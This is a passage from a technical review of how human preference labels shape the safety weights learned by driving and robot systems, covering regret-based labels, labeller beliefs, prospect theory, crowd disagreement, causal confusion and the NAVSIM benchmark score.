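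A viewer who judges by regret ranks the winning and losing clips equally, because the decision was the same. Their rank relative to the safe option shows whether the gamble was worth taking. These labels could reveal a safety weight even when no clip contains a crash, as long as viewers have a fair idea of the odds. Labels based on summed reward can do so only through people's mistakes, which are more common when two scores are close. The program then depends on those mistakes following exactly the pattern that the formula assumes.

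### The delivery grid

Knox and colleagues tested the first two scores with a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move took away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, coins added 1, and roadblocks took away 1. The researchers taught participants these values as dollar amounts and told them to maximise the van's financial result. Participants practised on small maps that each introduced one or two features, then drove the van twice on the full map.

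They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which summed reward and regret disagree. The final data contain 1,812 preferences from 50 people. This table gives the average loss of each score on choices held back from fitting, where lower is better:

| Score | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
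| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits people's preferences better than summed reward does, but neither predicts individual choices well. In a more direct test, among pairs with the same gap in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects. With between 18 and 90 preferences, rewards learned using regret led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned using summed reward. With several hundred, both worked well, but summed reward did so only with a second batch of pairs that the team had collected specifically to improve its results. Without that batch, it produced driving worse than random moves.

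The experiment is good evidence that people consider what could happen after a clip ends. But the van always went where its driver steered it, so nothing on the grid could go wrong by chance, and the experiment can't show whether people rate a reckless move lower when it happens to turn out well.

How the team filtered participants also matters for safety. Of the 143 participants, the researchers removed 58 who failed a test of how the game worked. They also removed 35 of the 85 who passed (41%) because they at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Knox and colleagues attribute these choices to misunderstanding or inattention, which is reasonable in a game with a stated score. Real driving has no stated score, and removing everyone who ever preferred the less safe clip would decide in advance how people weigh safety.

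### Asking about outcomes or decisions

If people can judge either outcomes or decisions, researchers could try to tell them which to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this with a similar delivery game.

The first was to display each clip's summed reward or regret beside the clip. People's choices became more consistent with whichever number they saw ($p < 0.01$ for both), even though nobody told them to use it. This is only a proof of concept, because displaying either number requires already knowing the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal.

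The second was to teach people to calculate one of the scores and use it. With ten people per group, this also worked for both scores ($p < 0.01$). People trained to use summed reward gave labels that fitted the assumed formula better than untrained people's labels did, but the rewards learned from them were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weaknesses of summed reward. In another experiment, they trained people on the delivery game and then collected labels on a different game, with a spaceship. Training in summed reward carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not, and participants reported more trouble concentrating. However, untrained people already followed regret more closely than people trained in summed reward followed summed reward.

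The third and easiest method was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards summed reward ($p < 0.05$). Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but this shift was not statistically significant. Each group had nine people, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

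Only one experiment added luck to the game, using tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but either decision can turn out well. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to focus people on where the van ended up but significantly moved their preferences towards regret instead, so researchers evidently can't assume that people will understand a question as intended.

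Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that these methods leave people's underlying reward unchanged and alter only how they express it. That is plausible when the experimenter has just taught everyone the same scoring rules. But people watching real driving bring their own concerns, and a question about good decisions might make them care more about caution than they otherwise would. The researchers also suggest collecting labels about both outcomes and decisions. In a lottery, the first kind shows that winning is better than losing, and the second shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. For driving, that would mean asking separately how the trip turned out and whether the car should have driven that way.

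### Viewers who are wrong about the road

Using regret has its own weakness, because it means assuming that viewers know what a perfect driver would do. Suppose a viewer wrongly believes that the road ahead is closed, and so prefers clips in which the car turns off early. If the program correctly models the road as open and treats the viewer as knowing this, it can account for these choices only by giving the car points for turning off.

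Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, avoid this with a score that adds the viewer's own estimate $V$ of what comes after the last state $s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The program learns $r$ and $V$ together, and the mistaken belief about the road ends up in $V$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that $r$ alone then ranks complete futures as the person would, under two assumptions about how people's choices between clips relate to their choices between complete futures. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

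This separation matters for safety. A viewer may dislike a car driving beside a cliff only because they expect it to fall. If the program stores that dislike as a reward, the car will keep avoiding cliffs even after it can pass them safely. Storing it in $V$ instead lets engineers replace the viewer's forecast with a better one. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the rewards learned by Christiano and colleagues already reflected what people expected to happen next, so ordinary summed-reward fitting mixes rewards with forecasts.

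But their score doesn't correct for luck. If a car overtakes blind and succeeds, it has gained the 5 points and is driving safely on the other side of the bend, so the reckless clip scores higher than one in which the car waits.

### What the viewer believes about the car

Dandekar and colleagues ask which belief about the car's ability would produce the best labels. Their main example is a choice between a short road along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. A clip shows the car completing the cliff road without trouble. The cliff road is better for a car that can repeat this exactly. A less precise car might go over the edge while copying the clip, or just after the point where the clip ended. A viewer who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road for both cars.

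They make the point more formally by changing the gamble that Knox and colleagues used. After the risky action, the car's own next move, rather than chance, now decides whether it wins or loses. A labeller who expects the car to choose well will prefer the risky action. If the trained car chooses the losing move more than half the time, it would have done better with the safe action. Conversely, a labeller who underestimates a capable car will prefer the safe action and give up a gain that the car would have secured.

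The ideal belief is therefore the one that leads to the best policy training can achieve with the given clips. Assuming perfect driving is right only if the car can drive perfectly and the labels are good enough to teach it to. Dandekar and colleagues use this ideal as a theoretical reference point and don't try to calculate it.

They then work out how much a wrong belief can cost. Suppose the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$ points. Let $J^*$ be the expected total reward after training on ideal labels and $J_\delta$ the total after training on these. Then

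$$J_\delta \ \ge\ J^*-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With an error of $\delta = 2$ points and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2 / 0.01 = 200 points. This bound holds because the error can make the labeller favour the wrong action in that state, and the car then loses up to $\delta$ points each time it is there. In the worst case, the car is always there, and the discounted weights of its steps, $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here.

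The worst case is far too pessimistic for most states. If the car spends 1% of its discounted time in the misjudged state, the loss is at most 2 points instead of 200. For several errors, a version of the bound adds them up, weighting each by the time spent in its state. All of this assumes one-step clips and a policy that stores a separate action for every state. In a neural network, an error about one cliff road could change how the car drives on others, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

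### A clumsy agent near a cliff

To test less restricted policies, Dandekar and colleagues used a grid of seven by seven squares with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that each cost 200. The agent made random moves a fixed share of the time, to stand in for limits such as imprecise steering. A program supplied the labels on 100 random trajectories, using its own assumption about how often the agent moved at random. The average total reward after training was as follows, with the best result for each agent in bold:

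| Random moves assumed by the labeller | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The two clumsier agents did best when the labels were based on a correct assumption about how clumsy they were. When the labels were based on a flawless agent, these agents learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

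The agent with 10% random moves is an exception, because it did twice as well when the labeller assumed it was flawless as when the labeller assumed the correct 10%. Results also don't get steadily worse as the assumption moves away from the truth. For the flawless agent, assuming 50% random moves was about as good as assuming 10% and clearly better than assuming 30%. For the two clumsiest agents, the worst assumption was 10%, even though 0% was further from the truth. So the experiment supports the warning about overestimating a clumsy agent more than it supports a general rule that more accurate beliefs give better results.

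The size of these effects probably also depends on the settings. The discount factor was 0.7, which makes a reward 30% less valuable for each extra step it takes to reach, so detours around the cliffs reduced the value of later rewards unusually sharply.

### Labels after a good or a bad example

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about a car affect their labels. They assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey traffic law, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no example.

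Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, and both cars in a pair followed the same route for the same time. One car got further by driving in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake, and the other drove more cautiously. In one pair, for example, one car overtook a slow vehicle on a single-lane road and the other stayed behind it. Participants also rated how strongly they preferred the clip they chose and how confident they were.

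After checks for attention, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of them to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers and compared the groups:

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.033 |
| Good example against bad example | 0.015 |
| Bad example against no example | 0.229 |
| Good example against no example | 0.847 |

People who had seen the bad example preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good one. The effect counts as small (Cliff's delta of 0.31). Excluding ties, a random person from the bad-example group would answer more cautiously than one from the good-example group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study doesn't establish which video changed people's labels.

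It is also uncertain whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about this car. Before labelling, the two groups that saw a video wrote down what skills the car should learn, and the language model GPT-4 scored how safe their comments made the car sound. Scores were lower after the bad example, which fits that explanation, but watching any crash might make people more cautious. Showing a third group a crash by an unrelated human driver would help distinguish the two explanations.

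The most debatable decision was to analyse only answers given with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues defend it as quality control. They say that comparing two videos takes effort and that, in their experience, low confidence in online surveys often means someone is rushing or not paying attention. They add that their statistical tests were conservative.

The drawback is that the filter removes unsure answers, and people should be unsure about close trade-offs between safety and time. The videos could also have affected confidence. If the crash made people surer of their cautious choices and less sure of their fast ones, more cautious answers would pass the filter, and the groups' remaining answers would differ even if their original choices were the same. Repeating the test on all the answers would show how much the result depends on the filter.

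### Informing labellers without steering them

If a single video can change labels, a company could use one to get the labels it wants. For example, showing only the car's best driving would make people more willing to approve fast manoeuvres. Dandekar and colleagues accept showing labellers examples only if the examples are representative. They recommend telling labellers about known limits, such as a wide turning circle, and, between rounds of training, showing them an unfiltered sample of how the car currently drives.

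This is sensible for a car that makes frequent mistakes, but harder to apply to a good one. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, a representative sample of an hour's driving would almost certainly contain no injury crashes, and the car would look flawless. Adding a crash would show the danger but suggest that crashes are common. The sample also shows the car as it is now, while the ideal belief concerns the car after training. Labels collected from people who have just watched a clumsy early version may make the finished car too timid.

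A company could give labellers the crash rate as a number instead, but people don't take small probabilities at face value either.

### How people weigh small chances

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people depart from simple averages when outcomes are uncertain. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use it to predict what drivers and people working with robots will do. The theory changes both the rewards and the probabilities. A reward $R$ feels like

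$$v(R)=\begin{cases}R^{\alpha} & R\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-R)^{\beta} & R<0\end{cases}$$

If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses matter more than gains of the same size. A probability $p$ counts as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\kappa}}{\big(p^{\kappa}+(1-p)^{\kappa}\big)^{1/\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa$ is below 1, people typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Gains and losses can have different values of $\kappa$.

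In an online survey, Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They would get a \$500 ticket for running a red light, or a late-return fine for stopping. The light had either a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red. When the chance was 5%, accelerating was the better choice on average, but most people still chose to stop. They were not answering carelessly, since they picked the better option 93% of the time when it was better by a wide margin.

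The prospect-theory model predicted the choices at 5% much better than a model based on average reward, and the two did about equally well at 95%. In the fitted model, drivers overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. But some of the questions gave no probability, and stopping is reasonable for someone who doesn't know the odds. Others may have stopped because they think running a red light is wrong, whatever the ticket costs, and their choices would look like an exaggerated fear of a small risk.

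The same paper includes a maze game, where traffic law can't influence people's choices. Twelve of 17 players chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 points on average. In another part of the maze, 15 of the 17 gave up a better average score to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10 points. Overweighting a 5% chance explains both choices, so the same habit can make a person bold or cautious, depending on whether the unlikely outcome is good or bad.

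The effect on a learned safety weight can be large. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, fitted prospect theory to 67 real encounters between cars at a roundabout and found a $\kappa$ of about 0.67. Suppose viewers weigh the chance of a crash in the same way, and would give a certain crash a penalty of 1,000 points. They compare a slow, safe drive with a faster one that has a stated chance $p$ of crashing. They are indifferent when the extra speed is worth $1{,}000\,w(p)$ points. A program that takes $p$ at face value divides this by $p$ and arrives at the wrong penalty:

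| Stated chance of a crash | Chance as viewers weigh it | Penalty the program infers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 880 |
| 5% | 11.5% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 4.2% | 4,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.94% | 9,400 |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 90,000 |

The viewers have the same attitude to crashes in every row. The figures are only illustrative, because Sun and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from decisions about merging, where the main risk was having to brake. But the figures suggest that a weight learned from questions about a 5% risk could be far lower than one learned from questions about the tiny risks of real driving.

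An engineer could fit $w$ and $v$ along with the reward, as Kwon and colleagues do for a reward that is already known. They warn that the extra parameters can overfit when data are scarce. If crashes are the only losses in the clips and $\beta$ is 1, doubling $\lambda$ has exactly the same effect on every choice as doubling the crash penalty. When the reward is unknown, the engineer therefore can't tell from the labels whether a person thinks crashes are very bad or dislikes losses of every kind. To find out, the engineer would have to include losses of known size that have nothing to do with safety, such as a fee for arriving late.

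## Can safety be recovered from labels that mix motives and people?

A program can recover a safety rule from ordinary labels if nearly all the labellers follow that rule and the clips differ in enough other ways. So far researchers have shown this only with simulated labellers. When some people accept more risk than others, pooling their labels hides the disagreement, and the most tolerant group can set the standard.

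### A divided crowd looks like a mild preference

Suppose 100 people compare the earlier clips of a car, in which clip A leaves the road once and gets 20 metres further than clip B. Seventy people choose B because they never accept leaving the road. Thirty choose A because they want to arrive sooner. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels gives B a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\ln\frac{7}{3}\approx 0.85$$

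points. One person who mildly prefers B, and picks it seven times in ten, would produce the same number. If the reward per metre stays at 0.1, the safety weight comes out at 2.85, so the car would leave the road whenever this gained more than 28.5 metres. Seventy of the 100 people would reject that at any distance.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis can tell these two crowds apart if the labels are anonymous and record only a choice between two options. A third crowd fits the same labels, in which 40 people firmly prefer B and the other 60 have no preference and guess. Two changes to the questionnaire would separate the three. The researchers could show the same person the same pair twice, and they could allow "no preference" as an answer:

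| Crowd | Two people disagree | One person contradicts their earlier answer | Answers "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 always choose B, 30 always choose A | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone mildly prefers B | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40 always choose B, 60 guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which makes a crowd look more firmly divided than it is.

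Varying the distance would help too. With a single weight of 2.85, the share choosing B should fall from 70% to about 10% when leaving the road gains 50 metres instead of 20. If the share stays at 70%, a single weight describes the crowd poorly.

Response times can also help, and collecting them requires no extra questions. Choices show how many people prefer each clip but not how strongly, so they aren't enough to estimate the average strength of preference in a mixed, anonymous group. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to estimate it from choices and response times together, using a model in which people answer faster when their preference is stronger. The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious about answering. Even a correct average wouldn't show that 70 people rule out leaving the road altogether.

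### How worse clips can push an unsafe one to the top

Pooling labels can also reverse the majority's choice. According to a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixed crowd's labels ranks clips by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each clip by its average share of the votes against the other clips. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the model's ranking matches the Borda ranking exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model.

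Add two clips to the example that cover the same distance as A but leave the road two and three times. The 70 cautious people rank the clips by departures. The other 30 put distance first and use departures only to break ties. If people compare every pair equally often, the votes are as follows:

| Clip | Against B | Against A | Against two departures | Against three departures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
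| B, no departures | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A, one departure | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Two departures | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| Three departures | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

The pooled reward ranks clip A above clip B, although 70% of people prefer B. A's average is high because everybody ranks it above the two worse clips. This is a problem for researchers who deliberately produce unsafe clips because they are scarce, since the extra clips can raise the score of a mildly unsafe one.

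### Finding what a crowd has in common

Lin and Brown, in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that people want different things but avoid the same dangers. They write the reward of a user of type $z$ as

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

The shared part of the reward is $-K$ for an unsafe action and zero otherwise. Personal taste alone can make the rewards of two $L$-step clips differ by at most $2L$ times the largest personal reward or penalty per step. If $K$ exceeds this, every user prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. A single reward fitted to unlimited pooled labels then also ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one, so pooling doesn't damage safety.

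When engineers add this pooled reward to the reward for a new task, they also add the crowd's other tastes, such as a favourite speed, and the biggest group's tastes can dominate. Lin and Brown prove that the pooled ranking is identical to one group's ranking if that group supplies a large enough share of the labels. In the four-clip example, the cautious group would need more than 75%. With 100 clips, 98 of them worse than A in the same way, it would need more than 99%.

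One method combines behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network compresses 16 answers from one user into four numbers that represent the user's tastes. The answers must be grouped by user, but the users can be anonymous. The method then trains a policy that takes the four numbers as input and behaves as that kind of user would like. Each setting of the numbers gives a different *skill*. For a new task, whose reward ignores safety, a second policy picks a skill at every step to collect as much of that reward as possible. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, any sequence of skills does too.

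Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. In one, a ball had to reach a target without touching hazards. In two others it had to keep to a set speed without crossing a wall, and in the remaining three a robot ran in a given direction under a speed limit. Simulated users wanted different targets, speeds or directions. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with reward relative to a method that knew the true safety penalty and violations relative to one that ignored safety:

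| Method | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Labels about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Pooled reward added to the task reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, learned through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills prevented about 97% of the violations without separate safety labels. They also needed much less tuning than the pooled reward, whose violations averaged 0.35 across ten weights. But labels about safety alone did slightly better on both measures. The gap was widest in the task with hazards, where violations were 0.02 with safety labels and 0.07 or 0.17 with skills.

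The crowd was simulated. A program computed every label from a reward that already contained a shared safety penalty, so the experiment shows that the method can find such a penalty, but not that real people's labels contain one. Lin and Brown make the same point. When they flipped labels at random, violations increased. The main tests also used 80,000 comparisons for each type of user, which would take one person about 67 hours at three seconds each. Christiano and colleagues managed with about 700 labels per task.

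The method can work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. In the running task, with 64-step clips and personal rewards of up to 1 per step, the theorem would require a penalty of more than 128. The experiments used a penalty of 10, and the skills still committed no violations in that task.

### When people tolerate different amounts of risk

Lin and Brown also consider users who agree on what is unsafe but accept different amounts of it. The only limit they all agree on is that of the most tolerant user. For example, if most people accept no near misses on a trip and one group accepts three, everyone agrees only that four is too many.

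Switching between skills can exceed even this limit. Suppose one skill has its three near misses in the first half of the trip and another has its three in the second half. A policy that uses the first skill and then the other has six near misses. Keeping to one skill for the whole trip avoids the problem, but then the car can't combine skills to do something new.

From the crowd of 70 cautious and 30 hurried people, the method would probably learn one skill that stays on the road and another that leaves it to save distance. A new task that rewards only saving distance would favour the second skill. The minority could then determine how the car drives, whereas the pooled reward gives the cautious majority at least some influence.

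### Common constraints beneath different aims

Demonstrations raise the same question, because people with different destinations may still obey the same rules. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of traveller on a small grid. One preferred grass and the other rocks, but neither could enter water. The program received ten routes from each kind, shuffled and without names.

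The program repeatedly estimates how likely each route is to come from each kind of traveller, adjusts the two sets of preferences, and looks for forbidden squares among those that no observed route crosses. It forbids a square if doing so makes the observed routes sufficiently more probable. For example, suppose ten possible routes are equally attractive and two of them cross an unvisited square. Forbidding that square leaves eight routes, so the probability of each rises from 1/10 to 1/8, and its logarithm rises by $\ln(10/8)\approx 0.22$. The program would forbid the square with a threshold of 0.05, but not with a threshold of 0.5. Shah and colleagues give 0.01 to 2 as the usual range for the threshold, so the engineer who sets it has a lot of influence over what counts as a rule.

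On a five-by-five grid, the method's mean squared error was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume everyone has the same aims. Separating the travellers by type can't explain most of that improvement, because a version that treated them as one type did nearly as well, with an error of 0.027 over 50 runs, against 0.023 for the version with two types.

The two-type version found about 96% of the forbidden squares, but about 13% of the squares it marked were allowed. Nobody had crossed them, and the program had no way to determine why. A single careless traveller causes the opposite error by crossing a lawn, which removes it from the list of possible constraints even if everyone else goes around it.

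More varied tasks can help with the unvisited squares. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Someone who does both jobs uses more of the kitchen, so the program has fewer harmless places to mistake for forbidden ones.

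Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more variety than this. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must keep each expert from earning a higher reward. A five-by-five grid with five actions would need 125 such policies. They consider exact recovery unrealistic and aim instead for a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is about as safe. This guarantee is useful only if the expert is safe.

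### Accidental cues that every clip shares

These methods look for what people's choices have in common, but clips can also share features that nobody cares about. *Causal confusion* means rewarding a feature that merely accompanies the preferred behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien and colleagues, gives an example from a simulated robot that feeds a patient. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model learned that moving it further back was better. As a result, it gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one at the mouth.

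The reward model was accurate on unseen labels, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% when trained on the true reward. A robot meant to scratch an itch succeeded in about 1% of attempts instead of 97%. In a reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles improved the results considerably, but an engineer has to know which inputs are irrelevant.

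Asking a larger crowd about the same clips wouldn't fix this, but people can say why they chose a clip.

### Tying a preference to its reason

Hwang and colleagues use people's reasons to restrict what the reward can depend on. In their method, ReCouPLe, a network turns a clip into a list of numbers $\phi$. A fixed language model turns the description of the task into a list $\theta$ and the reason into a list $\psi$, both of the same length as $\phi$. The reward is $\phi\cdot\theta$. The program splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

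$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

This also splits the reward into $r_{\parallel}=\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ and $r_{\perp}=\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to $r_{\parallel}$ alone, so the part connected with the reason has to account for the choice. A strict version also pushes $r_{\perp}$ to be equal for the two clips. A looser version instead pushes the preferred clip's advantage in $r_{\parallel}$ to be larger than its advantage in $r_{\perp}$, and fits the total reward to the choice as well.

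The choice between the strict and looser versions matters when the safer clip is slower. If someone prefers clip B "because it stays on the road", the strict version would train the reward to give no value to clip A's extra 20 metres, although the person never said the distance was worthless. The looser version can still give 2 points for the distance, as long as it gives more than 2 points for staying on the road.

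Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on four simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still ranked the correct clip higher. With camera images as input, the results were as follows:

| Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
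|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Plain labels, all four tasks | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The reward models trained on picking or pulling alone had clearly learned to judge by colour, since guessing would have scored 50%. Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons, because no single colour was right in all of them. Adding reasons closed most of the remaining gap.

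However, ReCouPLe had the benefit of reversed colours in all of these tests. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the network could have associated redness with the phrase "the cube is larger" and still fitted every label. Reasons seem to help the program use variety in the clips, but they may not make up for a lack of it.

Hwang and colleagues also tested transfer to a new task, picking and placing an object without a wall. They trained on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking and placing it with a wall in the way, and used no labels from the new task. The strict version ranked 66% of pairs from the new task correctly and the looser version 63%, compared with 55% for plain labels. That is an improvement, but a reward model that gets a third of pairs wrong would be a weak basis for a safety rule.

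People wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the strict version scored 78% on picking with swapped colours, close to the 82% it scored with reasons for all of them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names a feature it is unsure about before it asks for demonstrations, which could focus people's effort further.

Programs generated all the labels and reasons in the ReCouPLe experiments. In the transfer test, the program usually gave a reason that had contributed strongly to the choice. People may give less reliable reasons. For example, someone who preferred a slow clip because it was smooth might say they chose it because it was safer.

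### A habit that everyone shares

No labelling method can detect a danger that all the labellers overlook. If they all think a two-metre gap is fine at motorway speed, none of their choices will penalise it, and every skill learned from their labels may involve following that closely. Asking for reasons doesn't help, because nobody will mention the gap. Asking whether a clip is safe, as DROPJ does, fails in the same way, and so do the separate safety labels used with a cost limit. A written rule on stopping distance would catch the problem, unless the people who wrote it also think the gap is fine.

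Shared habits can also make a car too cautious. If no demonstrator uses a particular street, a program that looks for common constraints may treat it as forbidden. Asking the demonstrators does help here, since they can explain that they avoided the street only because it was slower.

### People at risk who have no vote

Passengers and pedestrians may disagree about what a car should do. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to judge accident scenarios as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Across four experiments, their answers depended strongly on their role. People tended to protect themselves even when another option was clearly better for the group, but less so when more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that people had adjusted their answers to look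 good. Similarly, in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, passengers were less willing than pedestrians or observers to let a car swerve off a cliff.

These dilemmas are much more extreme than the choices in most driving clips, so they don't show how far passengers and pedestrians differ over a gap of one metre. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) has a more suitable design. It covers nine common encounters between pedestrians and a self-driving golf cart, with some participants imagining that they are walking nearby and others that they are riding in the cart. The large driving dataset from Helou and colleagues can't provide this comparison because all its annotators were experienced drivers.

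Adding a few pedestrians to the crowd may change very little. Suppose 60% of passengers prefer a close pass that saves time, while 90% of pedestrians prefer a wider one. If pedestrians supply a tenth of the labels, the close pass still wins 55% of all labels, and the pooled reward still ranks it higher. In the version of Lin and Brown's crowd with different tolerances, adding pedestrians would not affect the shared limit, because stricter people don't change what the most tolerant group accepts.

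Separate questions can go to different people. A company could ask pedestrians whether a pass was safe, and ask passengers only about speed and comfort. In PreSa's human study, safety and performance were separate questions, but the same people answered both.

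## Does the learned balance hold in large driving models and on real roads?

Human judgements can change how a large driving model drives, but there is little evidence about how this affects safety. There also appears to be no published road test of a car that learned to balance safety and efficiency from people's comparisons. Most studies score short plans made from recorded scenes. When researchers let models keep driving in a simulator, some gains turned into losses.

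Large driving models are neural networks that take in camera images, and sometimes text, and plan the car's path for the next few seconds. In an *open-loop* test, the model plans once from a recorded scene, and its plan doesn't affect the images that follow. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the plan and the model plans again from the car's new position and view, so small errors can build up as they would on a road.

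### The NAVSIM score

Many of these models compete on a benchmark that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced in *NAVSIM*. The model plans four seconds of driving from a real recorded scene. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$N \cdot D \cdot \frac{5P+5T+2C}{12}$$

$N$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. $D$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. $P$ is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. $T$ is 1 unless the car comes too close to a collision, and $C$ is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

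The first two terms multiply the rest, so a drive that hits a pedestrian scores zero for that scene, however much progress it makes. This is a simple hand-written way of putting safety first. A safe, comfortable drive with 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 0.92.

The priority on safety weakens when scores are averaged over many scenes. Suppose a planner averages 0.9 when it doesn't crash. Crashing in one extra scene out of 100 lowers its average by 0.009, which about 2.2 percentage points more progress in the other 99 scenes would offset. The score also does badly on the parked-car test from Knox and colleagues. A car that stays parked, with nothing about to hit it, scores 7/12. A perfect drive scores 1 and a drive that ends in a crash or off the road scores 0, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked unless more than five drives in 12 end that way.

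That matters less for ranking planners, the score's intended use, than for training them. Dauner and colleagues compared 151 planners and found that the score predicted closed-loop results better than distance from the recorded human path did. They also warn that a high score doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, and that the original version leaves out traffic lights and stop signs. The second version adds penalties for running red lights and driving in the wrong direction.

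### Pairs that the score judges badly

Human drivers don't get full marks on the newer score, mostly because they sometimes leave the centre of their lane or make less progress than they could. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) used these cases to find pairs of plans that the score might rank wrongly. Each pair contains the recorded human drive and an alternative. In some pairs, one keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the rest, the alternative makes more progress and both have full marks on everything else.

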